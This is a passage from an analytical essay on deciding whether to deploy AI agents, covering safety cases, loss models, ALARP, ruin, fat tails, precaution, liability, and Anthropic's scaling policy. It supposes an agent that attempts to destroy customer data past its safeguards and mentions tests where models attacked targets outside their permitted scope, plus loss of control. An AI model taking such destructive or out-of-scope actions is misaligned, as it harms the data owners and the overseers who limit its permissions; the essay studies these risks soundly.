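A safety case is weaker when its conclusion depends on many claims. If the conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true, and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every part, and that calculations like this one often assume the claims are independent when they aren't.

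### Where the methods can be combined

A safety case can supply the ranges for a loss model. The operations company's case includes one claim about how often the agent attempts to destroy data and another about how often the safeguards fail. Suppose the developer's evidence supports a lognormal distribution for attempts, with a median of 0.1 a year and a 90% range of 0.01 to 1. The average is then about 0.27 a year, higher than the median because the distribution has a long upper tail.

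The company's own tests give the other range, which has an upper bound of 1% after 300 tests without a failure. If the company considered every failure rate equally likely before testing, the expected failure rate is now 1 in 302, or about 0.33%.

| Estimate of how often the safeguards fail | Chance of permanent loss a year | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 0.33% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Upper bound, 1% | 0.27% | 0.1% |

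With the average estimate, the agent is just within the limit, and the expected loss from severe failures falls from $500,000 to about $44,000 a year. The operations agent is then worth more than the narrower one if the new safeguards cost less than about $500,000 a year. With the upper bound, the agent exceeds the limit. If the company ran more tests and reached 1,000 without a failure, the upper bound would fall to 0.3% and the chance of permanent loss to about 0.08%, so both estimates would be within the board's limit. Making 1,000 attempts to destroy test data would take a few weeks, whereas testing the agent's own failure rate directly would take centuries.

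Murray and colleagues suggest that a risk model can also serve as evidence in a safety case, for example to support the claim that a company has identified and estimated all the key hazards. The operations company could use its loss model to decide which claim to test next. Halving the range for the cost of an outage would hardly affect the decision to deploy, but better evidence about attempts could reverse it.

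An insurer can contribute experience from many companies, which neither of the other methods provides. Three hundred firms the size of the operations company would complete 30 million tasks in a year. If they all used the same version of an agent for similar work and reported every severe failure, an insurer could learn in one year what would take a single firm 300 years. In practice, the firms would have different tasks and permissions, and some would miss failures or not report them. Developers see even more tasks than insurers, but they may not learn what happened to the customer afterwards.

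The insurer would learn the most from this experience if its customers kept the records that a good safety case requires, such as the model version, the agent's permissions and every blocked attempt. Blocked attempts are especially useful because they are nine times as common as severe failures when the safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, and 99 times as common when they stop 99 in 100. At the operations company's estimated rate of 0.1 attempts per firm a year, 300 similar firms would record about 30 attempts a year, which is enough to check whether the estimate is roughly right without waiting for anyone to lose their data.

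## Where does weighing cost against risk fail for catastrophic or irreversible harm?

Weighing cost against risk works well for the operations company's outages, which are frequent, affordable and repairable. Critics argue that it fails when a loss would end the company, could be of any size, can't be undone or has an unknown probability. Usually, these arguments show only that a calculation is incomplete. But some harms can't be weighed because nobody can credibly estimate their size or likelihood.

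### Proportionality at its most demanding

The bare expected-value rule is easy to criticise. British safety law weighs cost against risk more strictly, under a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, enforces it. An organisation must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would grossly exceed the benefit.

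HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes this test from a 1949 court case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. An employer must adopt a safeguard unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a safeguard can be compulsory even if it costs more than it saves. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

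HSE has no formula for "gross" disproportion, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb. A safety measure could cost up to three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public before the cost counted as grossly disproportionate.

These multiples apply to risks to people's lives, so using them for money is only an analogy, but it shows how much the test can change a decision. If the operations company switched to the narrower agent, it would give up $540,000 a year in other benefits to remove $500,000 a year of expected severe losses. The company should keep the operations agent under the expected-value rule, since it gains $40,000 a year by doing so, but should switch under ALARP, because a cost 1.08 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

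ALARP also works within limits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands.

| Band | One person's risk of death a year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Change or stop the activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable and review it periodically |
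| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

HSE sets a separate limit for accidents at major industrial sites that could kill 50 or more people at once, and regards a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year as intolerable. It based this limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

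The figures are guidelines, and most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work. HSE still relies on the framework, but wrote it for its own decisions and does not offer it as guidance to companies.

The unacceptable band addresses the objection that a rich enough company could buy the right to impose any risk. HSE similarly objects that pure cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on risk. It also believes that society rejects some hazards, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. HSE gives no numerical threshold for these hazards, so a deployer has to work out which harms qualify.

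### Ruin

A company can recover from an ordinary loss over several years, but not from one that closes it. If the operations company has a 1% chance of a severe failure each year, its chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

The annual calculation leaves out the earnings the company would lose in later years if a severe failure closed it. A net value of $2.2 million a year would add up to $44 million over 20 years if the company were certain to stay open, but on average it would still be open at the start of only 18.2 of those years. If the company pays out its gains to its owners each year, the operations agent is therefore worth about $40 million over the whole period. The narrower agent, which has no severe failures in this example, is worth $43.2 million. The operations agent is thus worth about $3 million less over 20 years, even though it is worth $40,000 more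 in any single year.

The expected-value rule can account for this if the company counts everything it would lose. A severe failure in the first year would cost the company its $50 million of assets and the chance to use the narrower agent for the next 19 years, worth another $41 million. A 1% chance of losing $91 million is an expected loss of $910,000, compared with the $500,000 in the original calculation. With that correction, the narrower agent is the better choice from the start.

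A deeper objection is that an average over many companies is irrelevant to any one of them. If 1,000 companies each used the operations agent for 20 years, about 818 would survive with gains of roughly $54 million each, and about 182 would go bankrupt. Only an investor with a stake in all of them would get the $40 million average. This is a good reason for the company to be risk-averse, which it can do by using one of the formulas that give extra weight to large losses.

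A small enough added chance of ruin can be acceptable. HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so someone who accepts an extra one-in-a-million risk to have electricity at home is hardly reckless. Likewise, a company that already has a 2% chance of failing each year for ordinary commercial reasons can accept a further 0.001 percentage points for a useful agent. The same reasoning does not justify adding a full percentage point, which would raise the company's yearly risk of failure by half.

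The objection is much stronger when nothing can replace what is lost. A bankrupt company's customers can find another supplier, and its investors usually own other shares, but there is only one human population. Small annual risks also add up if nobody reduces them. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 years. A risk of harm on that scale may therefore be unacceptable if it continues indefinitely, even if it looks acceptable in any one year.

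### Losses without a limit

An expected loss is useful only if it approaches a finite value as an analyst includes rarer and larger disasters. Suppose a $1 million loss has a 10% chance of happening in a year, and larger losses are less likely. The expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls as losses grow.

| Size of loss | Expected loss if each tenfold larger loss is 100 times less likely | If it is 10 times less likely | If it is 5 times less likely |
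|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| $100 million | $1,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| $1 billion | $100 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Total so far | $111,100 | $400,000 | $1.5 million |

If each tenfold larger loss is 100 times less likely, the total never exceeds about $111,111. In the other two cases, the total grows without limit as the analyst adds rows, so there is no finite expected loss to compare with the benefit.

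Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that catastrophes tend to create this problem because we know so little about them. He defines a distribution as "fat-tailed" if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

Suppose an analyst knows that outcomes follow a bell curve but doesn't know how wide it is. The curve might be much wider than the best estimate, which would make extreme outcomes far more likely. When the analyst averages over the possible widths, the result has a fatter tail than any single bell curve. More data would help, but very little exists on disasters that nobody has experienced.

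Weitzman combines this with a standard assumption about risk aversion, that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. The expected benefit of saving one more dollar for the future is then infinite, a result economists call the dismal theorem. Taken literally, the result implies that society should give up almost everything it has today to reduce the risk.

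Weitzman's main example shows how a little uncertainty can make extreme outcomes more likely. From 22 climate studies, he estimates a 1% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C. He then allows for the extra greenhouse gases that warming would release from thawing soils. This feedback is modest in itself, but it amplifies the others, and he now estimates a 1% chance of more than 22°C of warming. He stresses that these estimates are extremely crude.

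Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that a fat tail isn't enough to produce an infinite loss. In the table, even the losses that become 100 times less likely at each step have a fat tail by Weitzman's definition, yet their total is finite. What matters is how fat the tail is compared with people's aversion to risk. In Nordhaus's simplified version, k is higher for thinner tails and α is higher for more risk-averse people. Expected utility, the average value people place on the possible outcomes, is finite only if:

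k + 2 − α > 0

It is finite when k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite when k = 1 and α = 3.5. Whether the result is finite also depends on the measure. Weitzman uses the expected value of an extra dollar, which is finite only if k + 1 − α > 0. Nordhaus says his k = 1.5 example is finite on this measure too, but k + 1 − α is exactly zero in that example, so it is infinite by his own condition.

Nordhaus's best objection is to the assumption that total loss is infinitely bad. If deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion, this assumption implies that we should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰, which is absurd. If we treat the disaster as extremely bad instead of infinitely bad, the expected loss becomes finite. Nordhaus also points out that the theorem includes no policies. An infinite expected loss can't guide action if nothing we do would prevent the worst outcomes.

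Weitzman accepts the need for a finite value. He gets one by pricing the risk of losing civilisation, similar to the value governments place on preventing a death. But the answer then depends heavily on a price that nobody can observe.

The expected cost of a catastrophe is very sensitive to its estimated probability. In 2001, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued preventing one death at about £1 million. HSE meant this figure for small reductions in many people's risks, not as the price of a particular life, let alone everyone's. As a rough calculation, applying it to the deaths of 8 billion people gives a cost of £8 quadrillion, without counting future generations. The expected cost would then be £8 million a year if the annual probability were one in a billion, and £8 billion a year if it were one in a million.

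Nordhaus offers a practical test of whether the tail of rare, extreme events matters. An engineer deciding how far buildings should be from an earthquake fault might start by ignoring anything rarer than a once-in-100-years earthquake, then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the safe distance stays at about 100 metres, the rarer earthquakes don't affect the decision. If it keeps growing as rarer earthquakes are included, there is no best distance.

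The operations company's own account passes this check because it leaves out harm to other people and so has a maximum loss of $50 million.

### The value of waiting

A company can also go wrong with the expected-value rule if it compares deploying now only with never deploying, because it could often wait, learn more and decide later. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice carries a hidden loss, because it gives up the chance to act on later information. Even someone who is indifferent to risk should count this loss.

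Suppose the operations company has to dismantle its old systems to deploy an agent and can't go back. The agent would earn $2.7 million a year after recoverable losses. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would take effect when it moves customers' data to new servers in the second year. If it did, the company would earn nothing that year and lose its $50 million. By the end of the first year, the developer will know whether the flaw exists.

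| Choice | Two-year result with no flaw (90%) | With a flaw (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Deploy now, with no way back | $5.4 million | −$47.3 million | $130,000 |
| Wait a year, then deploy only if there is no flaw | $2.7 million | $0 | $2.43 million |
| Deploy now, but withdraw if there is a flaw | $5.4 million | $2.7 million | $5.13 million |

A company that considered only the first two options would deploy to gain $130,000. Waiting is worth $2.3 million more. All of the value of waiting comes from the developer's findings, because without them the company would expect to lose money in the second year and would never deploy. Arrow and Fisher called this kind of benefit quasi-option value.

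Being able to withdraw the agent is better still. If the company kept its old systems running for a year, it could deploy immediately and withdraw in time, so it could rationally pay up to $2.7 million for that option.

The option to wait also lowers the acceptable level of risk. Deploying now is better than never deploying if the chance of a flaw is below about 10.2%, but it is better than waiting only if the chance is below 5.4%.

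But waiting has value only if useful information will arrive in time. The company would learn almost nothing about severe failures from another year of its own clean record, so before delaying, it should identify what it expects to learn and from whom.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. Suppose the old systems are insecure, and attackers might destroy the same data and bankrupt the company during the year of waiting. If the chance of this is above about 4.4%, waiting is worse than deploying now. Similarly, if a hospital waits for better evidence about an agent that catches prescribing errors, patients may die from errors the agent would have caught. HSE warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which the need for more information becomes an excuse to avoid deciding.

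The argument from irreversibility favours whichever choice keeps more options open, which is not always the most cautious one. A company can include this argument in an ordinary calculation by adding "wait" and "deploy reversibly" to its list of alternatives.

### Unknown probabilities

All of these calculations need a probability. When nobody can estimate one, HSE turns to the precautionary principle. Under the United Nations' 1992 version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

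HSE applies the principle only if evidence or a plausible causal theory gives good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. It then works from a credible bad scenario. For example, it may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and require very strict controls on exposure.

Under maximin, a more extreme rule, the company would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, without using probabilities. The operations agent's worst outcome is bankruptcy. The narrower agent would still leave the company $1.8 million better off in a year with ten recoverable failures, more than twice the usual number. The company would therefore choose the narrower agent whether a severe failure happens once a century or once in a million years.

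Ignoring probability is also maximin's main weakness. The economist John Harsanyi objected that someone who followed maximin would have to refuse a good job in another city because the plane there might crash. The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable only when the probabilities are very hard to know, the worst outcome is intolerable, and the chooser cares little about gains above the safe minimum.

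The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a less extreme position in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). He argues that people often fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions because the costs come now and the benefits much later. He favors special precautions against catastrophes even when nobody can assign them a probability, but he would still consider what those precautions cost.

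The operations company can apply this without knowing how often severe failures happen. Even if the operations agent never had one, it would be worth only $540,000 a year more than the narrower agent, so choosing the narrower agent costs at most that much and avoids a possible loss of $50 million. Leaving the work undone would also avoid that loss but could cost up to $2.7 million a year, so it is a much worse precaution.

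A common objection is that precaution can forbid every option. An administrator with a grudge could destroy the same backups the agent could. If nobody did the work, customers' computers would go without security updates, and attackers could destroy the data instead. The company can make any option look unacceptable by imagining that option's worst case in enough detail. Sunstein himself makes this objection to broader versions of the principle.

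HSE has faced the same problem with physical hazards. A ban on one solvent may lead factories to use a more dangerous one, and a fan that removes fumes from a workshop may blow them towards the neighbours. It therefore compares the risk that a measure removes with the risks that it adds. Precaution then still involves weighing risks, but with more emphasis on the worst ones.

Weighing cost against risk can also support opposite conclusions when the probabilities are tiny. If human extinction costs £8 quadrillion, a critic can justify spending £8 million a year against any AI agent by claiming it has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction each year. A supporter can reply that the agent has the same chance of preventing it. Neither has any evidence, and they seem to need less of it as the imagined harm grows.

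HSE's demand for a good reason would exclude most claims like these, but not loss of control, which has a plausible causal theory and some relevant evidence behind it, including tests in which models attacked real targets outside their permitted scope. We can't reasonably treat the probability of loss of control as zero, but we don't know it well enough to calculate expected harm.

For smaller disasters, a company usually knows something about the probability, even if it can't give an exact figure. If the company counts the years it would lose to bankruptcy, a severe failure costs it up to $91 million, so the operations agent is better than the narrower one if severe failures happen less than about 0.006 times a year. If the plausible rates run from 0.0001 to 0.005, the company can deploy the operations agent without knowing which rate is right. If they run from 0.001 to 0.1, it can still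 take an average, but the answer will depend mainly on how it chose the range.

### Safeguards that cannot replace one another

Proportionality usually lets a company buy whichever safeguard reduces its expected loss most cheaply. Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that this is a mistake when the harm is irreversible. They set out to prove that no amount of review or capacity to undo damage can replace prevention.

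In this model, review means catching harmful actions, and reversibility means undoing damage or limiting its spread. Prevention means making a class of actions impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to take them. The deployer sets a limit on conditional value at risk, calculated here over the worst 1% of cases.

Suppose an irreversible event has probability p and costs at least θ. Without prevention, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases must be at least:

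θ × p ÷ 0.01

If p is above 1%, the minimum is θ. In an example with invented numbers, p is about 0.59% and θ is $50,000, so the minimum is about $29,700, already far above the deployer's limit of $2,500. Even if review and reversibility eliminated every recoverable loss, the actual average would be about $148,000, or 59 times the limit. It exceeds the minimum because the typical catastrophe costs well over $50,000. The cheapest acceptable design makes about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible, even though a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review.

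The mathematics is correct, but most of the conclusion follows from one assumption, that review can't stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this. If review blocks such an action with probability q, the minimum loss shrinks to 1 − q times its original size, and review can partly replace prevention. They present their result as a claim about how a particular system's controls are arranged, one that each deployer has to defend, rather than as a universal law.

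Their earlier simulation does not make this assumption. Review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines, and more review does reduce the chance of a catastrophe, while more reversibility has no effect. With review alone, about 6.6 catastrophes still occur per 10,000 sessions, or about 660 a year for a deployer that runs a million sessions annually.

The claim about reversibility is therefore true almost by definition, since irreversible harm can't be undone. The claim about review depends on timing. Reading the logs an hour later can't prevent an irreversible action, but requiring a person's approval beforehand can. Nagaraj and Lee also extend the result to safeguards that operate while the agents are running, again assuming that these safeguards can't change how often irreversible events occur.

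For the operations company, θ is $50 million and p is about 1% a year, so the minimum is about $50 million, in line with the conditional value at risk it has already calculated. If the board's limit were $20 million, an approver who stopped 60% of the remaining destructive actions would meet it. Approval could replace prevention in this case if the approver kept paying attention.

Whether a harm is irreversible also depends partly on the system's design. If the company keeps a second copy of its backups beyond the agent's reach, it can recover if the agent destroys the originals. The copy doesn't help if the agent publishes customers' medical records, because the company can't undo the disclosure once people have read them. A single figure for how well the safeguards work would hide this difference, so the company should estimate their effect on each kind of harm separately.

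HSE ranks safeguards similarly, without a theorem. It prefers avoiding a hazard to controlling it, and it does not accept that a company may pursue any activity just because controls are available. It says it would not license the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in which boiling cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction and produce more heat. Giving an AI agent an account that can't delete the backups is the equivalent of choosing a safer reactor.

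### Better inputs or a different rule?

All five problems call for a better calculation, but for three of them the correction may not be enough.

| Problem | Correction | When the correction is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ruin | Count the future that would be lost | Nothing could replace what is lost, and nobody can price it |
| Fat tails | Repeat the calculation with rarer and larger disasters | The answer keeps changing because the harm has no credible maximum |
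| Irreversible choices | Add waiting, and deploying with a way back, to the options | Rarely, since both can be valued like any other option |
| Unknown probability | Find the rate at which the decision would change | Plausible rates lie far on both sides of it, and no evidence will narrow them in time |
| Safeguards that aren't interchangeable | Estimate their effect on each kind of harm separately | Rarely, if the company knows which actions each safeguard can stop |

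Weighing cost against risk fails when the harm has no credible maximum or monetary value, or when nobody can narrow its probability enough to decide. Loss of control has both problems. An analyst can still calculate an expected loss, but could justify either unlimited precautions or none by changing the monetary value placed on civilisation or the tiny probability assigned to the harm.

A deployment with some conceivable link to catastrophe may still be justified, but not by weighing cost against risk. A deployer can instead rule out the actions that would make the catastrophe possible, which requires a credible account of how it could happen but no estimate of its probability. The deployer can then use proportionality to choose among the remaining options. HSE's framework likewise rules out unacceptable risks before it compares costs and benefits.

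Weighing cost against risk still works for the operations company's own decision. Its loss has a maximum, it can buy a safer agent, and the riskier agent's $40,000-a-year advantage disappears once the company counts the years it would lose to bankruptcy.

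## What if the loss falls on people outside the organisation?

A severe failure of the operations agent causes $350 million of harm, but the company has only $50 million of assets to lose, so outsiders bear the other $300 million. The company leaves their losses out of its calculation, and including them reverses the decision to deploy.

Suppose a new safeguard would prevent 90% of severe failures at a cost of $600,000 a year.

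| Per year | Counting only the company's losses | Counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $800,000 | $3.8 million |
| Net value without the safeguard | $2.2 million | −$800,000 |
| Expected loss the safeguard prevents | $450,000 | $3.15 million |
| Net value with the safeguard | $2.05 million | $1.75 million |

The company rationally skips the safeguard, because it would be spending $600,000 to save $450,000. For everyone together, the safeguard is worth more than five times its price. Deployment passes the social test only with the safeguard, because without it the agent does more harm than good. Even with the safeguard, the narrower agent would be a better choice. It has no severe failures, so it is worth $2.16 million a year in both columns.

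The table counts only the company's yield as a benefit. If customers also gain, such as from faster repairs, their gain belongs in the right-hand column. That gain would have to exceed $800,000 a year to justify deploying the agent without the safeguard.

A company that expects a long future has better incentives than those in the table. If it counts the years it would lose to bankruptcy, a severe failure costs it up to $91 million, so the safeguard saves it about $820,000 a year and is worth buying. But the company would reject an equally effective safeguard that cost $1 million. A start-up with six months of cash left has even less reason to be careful.

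### The judgment-proof problem

Companies normally have a reason to avoid harming outsiders, because the victims can sue for damages. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell explained why this incentive fails when the damages exceed what the company owns. A failure that did $3.5 billion of harm would cost the operations company no more than one that did $50 million.

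Shavell found that a party unable to pay for all the harm it causes takes too little care, engages in too much risky activity, and has too little reason to buy liability insurance, because the insurance would mostly pay debts it could otherwise escape. Here, the company skips the safeguard, deploys an agent that does more harm than good, and gains little from a larger insurance policy.

A company can also make the problem worse on purpose. If it put the agent in a subsidiary with only $5 million in assets, the safeguard would save the subsidiary $45,000 a year, even though the agent would be just as dangerous.

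### Can the law close the gap?

**Strict liability** makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside an agent whose logs may be incomplete. But a company without enough money still could not compensate them in full.

Shavell found that negligence, the usual alternative to strict liability, can work slightly better on a party that cannot pay in full, because taking reasonable care removes its liability altogether. If courts required the $600,000 safeguard as reasonable care, the company would buy it when it owned more than $60 million, compared with about $67 million under strict liability. With $50 million, it would skip the safeguard under either rule.

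Courts could also hold the developer liable, since it may have far more assets than the deployer and can change the model. But a deployer that expects the developer to pay has less reason to restrict the agent's permissions.

**Compulsory insurance** would bring in an insurer that can pay. Suppose the law required cover for the full $350 million. If expenses and profit took 35% of the premium, as in the earlier example, covering severe failures without the safeguard would cost about $5.4 million a year, which is more than the agent yields. With the safeguard, cover would cost about $540,000 and the agent would be worth about $1.56 million to the company, so it would switch to the narrower agent, which is also the best choice for society.

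Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place. Shavell showed in a 2005 paper that it can weaken a company's incentives if the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is. Enough cover also has to be available. The largest specialist AI policies pay about $50 million, so requiring $350 million would currently amount to a ban. A ban would be right for the agent without the safeguard but too strict for the agent with it.

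**Punitive damages for near misses** would make a company pay before a disaster, while it still has money. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes them in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add damages for the risk of that catastrophe, which nobody could have compensated.

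The arithmetic is simplest if every blocked attempt to destroy data counts as a near miss. The operations company's existing safeguards block nine attempts for each one that succeeds. To account for the $300 million that outsiders would lose in a successful attempt, the court would have to charge $33.3 million for each blocked one, or an average of $3 million a year. The new safeguard would block 99 attempts for each one that succeeded, so the charge would drop to about $3 million per blocked attempt, or $300,000 a year. The company would therefore save $2.7 million a year in damages and $450,000 in its own losses. The total, $3.15 million, equals what the safeguard saves the company and outsiders combined.

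To achieve this, a court would have to estimate how close each near miss came to disaster. A flat fine would penalise better safeguards, because they turn more attempts into near misses. The method also fails for the most careless companies, because they can't pay the charge. If the safeguards blocked only half of all attempts, the right charge would be $300 million, six times what the company owns. And a company that faces a $33 million charge for each near miss has a strong reason not to look for them. This is a serious drawback for AI agents, because companies found so many of the known incidents by searching their own logs.

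Direct regulation does not depend on a company's ability to pay for harm, because a regulator can require safeguards before anything goes wrong. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that regulation works better than liability when companies cannot pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, but worse when they know much more than the regulator about their own risks. The condition that favours regulation and the one that favours liability both hold for AI agents.

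Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers apply their own thresholds, which vary between companies and often lack the safety margins that European regulatory documents require. Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require frontier developers, which build the most capable models, to test those models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose incidents. Those obligations would not apply to the operations company, which only uses a model.

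For this company, a simple rule would probably work best, such as a ban on giving any agent the power to delete every copy of a customer's data. A regulator could enforce that without understanding the model. Ordinary liability is enough for recoverable failures, because the company can afford to pay for them.

### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

An activity passes the social test if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never do so. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar rule that risk managers sometimes use, called "globally at least equivalent". It allows a new risk if risk elsewhere falls by at least as much, although the people who bear the new risk may not benefit from the reduction.

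Suppose the operations company has 500 customers who share the harm equally. Without the safeguard, each has a 1% chance a year of losing $600,000 that nobody will repay, which is an average loss of $6,000 a year. Lowering fees to offset this would cost the company $3 million a year, more than the $2.2 million it gains from the agent. With the safeguard, the average loss falls to $600 per customer. The company could offset that with $300,000 in discounts and still gain $1.75 million.

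The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic is a plausible example, because most people both impose its risks and benefit from it. On this view, the company may use the agent with the safeguard and the discounts, but it may not keep the whole gain.

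A stricter view requires consent even when the benefits are shared. In medical research, the Nuremberg Code of 1947 calls the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential", so a doctor cannot secretly enrol patients in a trial even if they would probably benefit. On this view, the company would have to tell its customers how often it thinks the agent might destroy their data and how little the company could repay. It could then use the narrower agent for anyone who refused.

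The company could ask its direct customers for consent, but it would struggle to ask everyone whose records those customers hold. If imposing any risk, however small, required consent, drivers would need permission from every stranger they passed. Robert Nozick raised this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asking how small the probability of a rights-violating harm must be for imposing that risk not to violate anyone's rights.

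Hansson's view is more workable for data loss, because money can make up for most of it. The demand for consent is more persuasive when the possible harm is death, since no discount can compensate someone who has died. When the risk is a global catastrophe, it is impossible to ask everyone, and requiring unanimous consent would let one person block deployment. The closest substitute for consent is a decision by a government that answers to the people at risk. At present, AI developers largely make that decision themselves.

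### When rivals set the standard

Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk set a limit on absolute risk that did not normally depend on other companies. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise to meet such a limit regardless of what rivals do.

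Anthropic's reason was a collective-action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

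The argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a deployment adds to what would exist without it. Invented numbers show how it works.

| Chance of catastrophe a year | The careful developer continues | It pauses and rivals carry on as before | It pauses and rivals expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the careful developer | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| From its rivals | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Total | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

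If a careful developer's rivals would expand when it paused, it reduces the total risk by continuing, even though its own models are dangerous, but if they would carry on as before, continuing increases the total risk. The argument depends on a prediction about rivals, which Anthropic supports more with reasoning than with evidence. A pause could also change what governments do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, consider it a credible signal of danger that could have prompted action on the collective problem.

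They also point out that the old promise was never unconditional. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended this to cases where a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

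Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, still includes some commitments that depend on the company's rivals. If Anthropic is about to have a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safety. Neither commitment covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation that the policy was rewritten to address. In other cases, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

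### How total risk can climb unnoticed

Comparing each deployment with what rivals are already doing can hide a large increase in total risk. Suppose every new model adds 10% to the existing risk, and each developer considers this small. After eight releases the total has more than doubled, and after 25 it is over ten times higher. No decision looked reckless, because each developer compared its model with a baseline that earlier releases had raised.

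The developer also contributes to the baseline risk. Anthropic's policy refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but thezvi lists several ways Anthropic speeds up its competitors. Competitors train models on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their own research and learn from ideas that spread from Anthropic. Anthropic's success also attracts investment to the industry, and rivals push harder when they are behind. A company that counts these effects as background risk will underestimate how much risk it adds.

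Anthropic has taken some precautions against this. Its policy requires its risk reports to cover absolute as well as marginal risk. In its February report, Anthropic defined absolute risk as the level of risk the industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. If that level is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its marginal contribution is small, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

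If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and then inform the board and the trust.

These rules make it harder for risk to rise unnoticed, but they do not cap it. Anthropic also decides for itself whether absolute risk is high and whether the comparison with rivals played a major role. Williams and Freund expect the public to react less if Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk in a report while defending deployment than if it pauses. They still prefer the new policy, because keeping the old promise and relying on its escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

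Anthropic's own argument supports regulation, since a rule that binds every developer removes the fear of falling behind. The policy says that the best way to apply its recommendations would probably be through third parties with authority over all frontier developers. Williams and Freund think that, by this logic, Anthropic should push harder for such rules.

### Anthropic's cost-benefit finding

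In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It did not need the marginal-risk argument to reach this conclusion, because it gave each main risk it considered a rating of low or very low. It counted as benefits what it could do for the world as a leading AI company beyond what the industry would do anyway.

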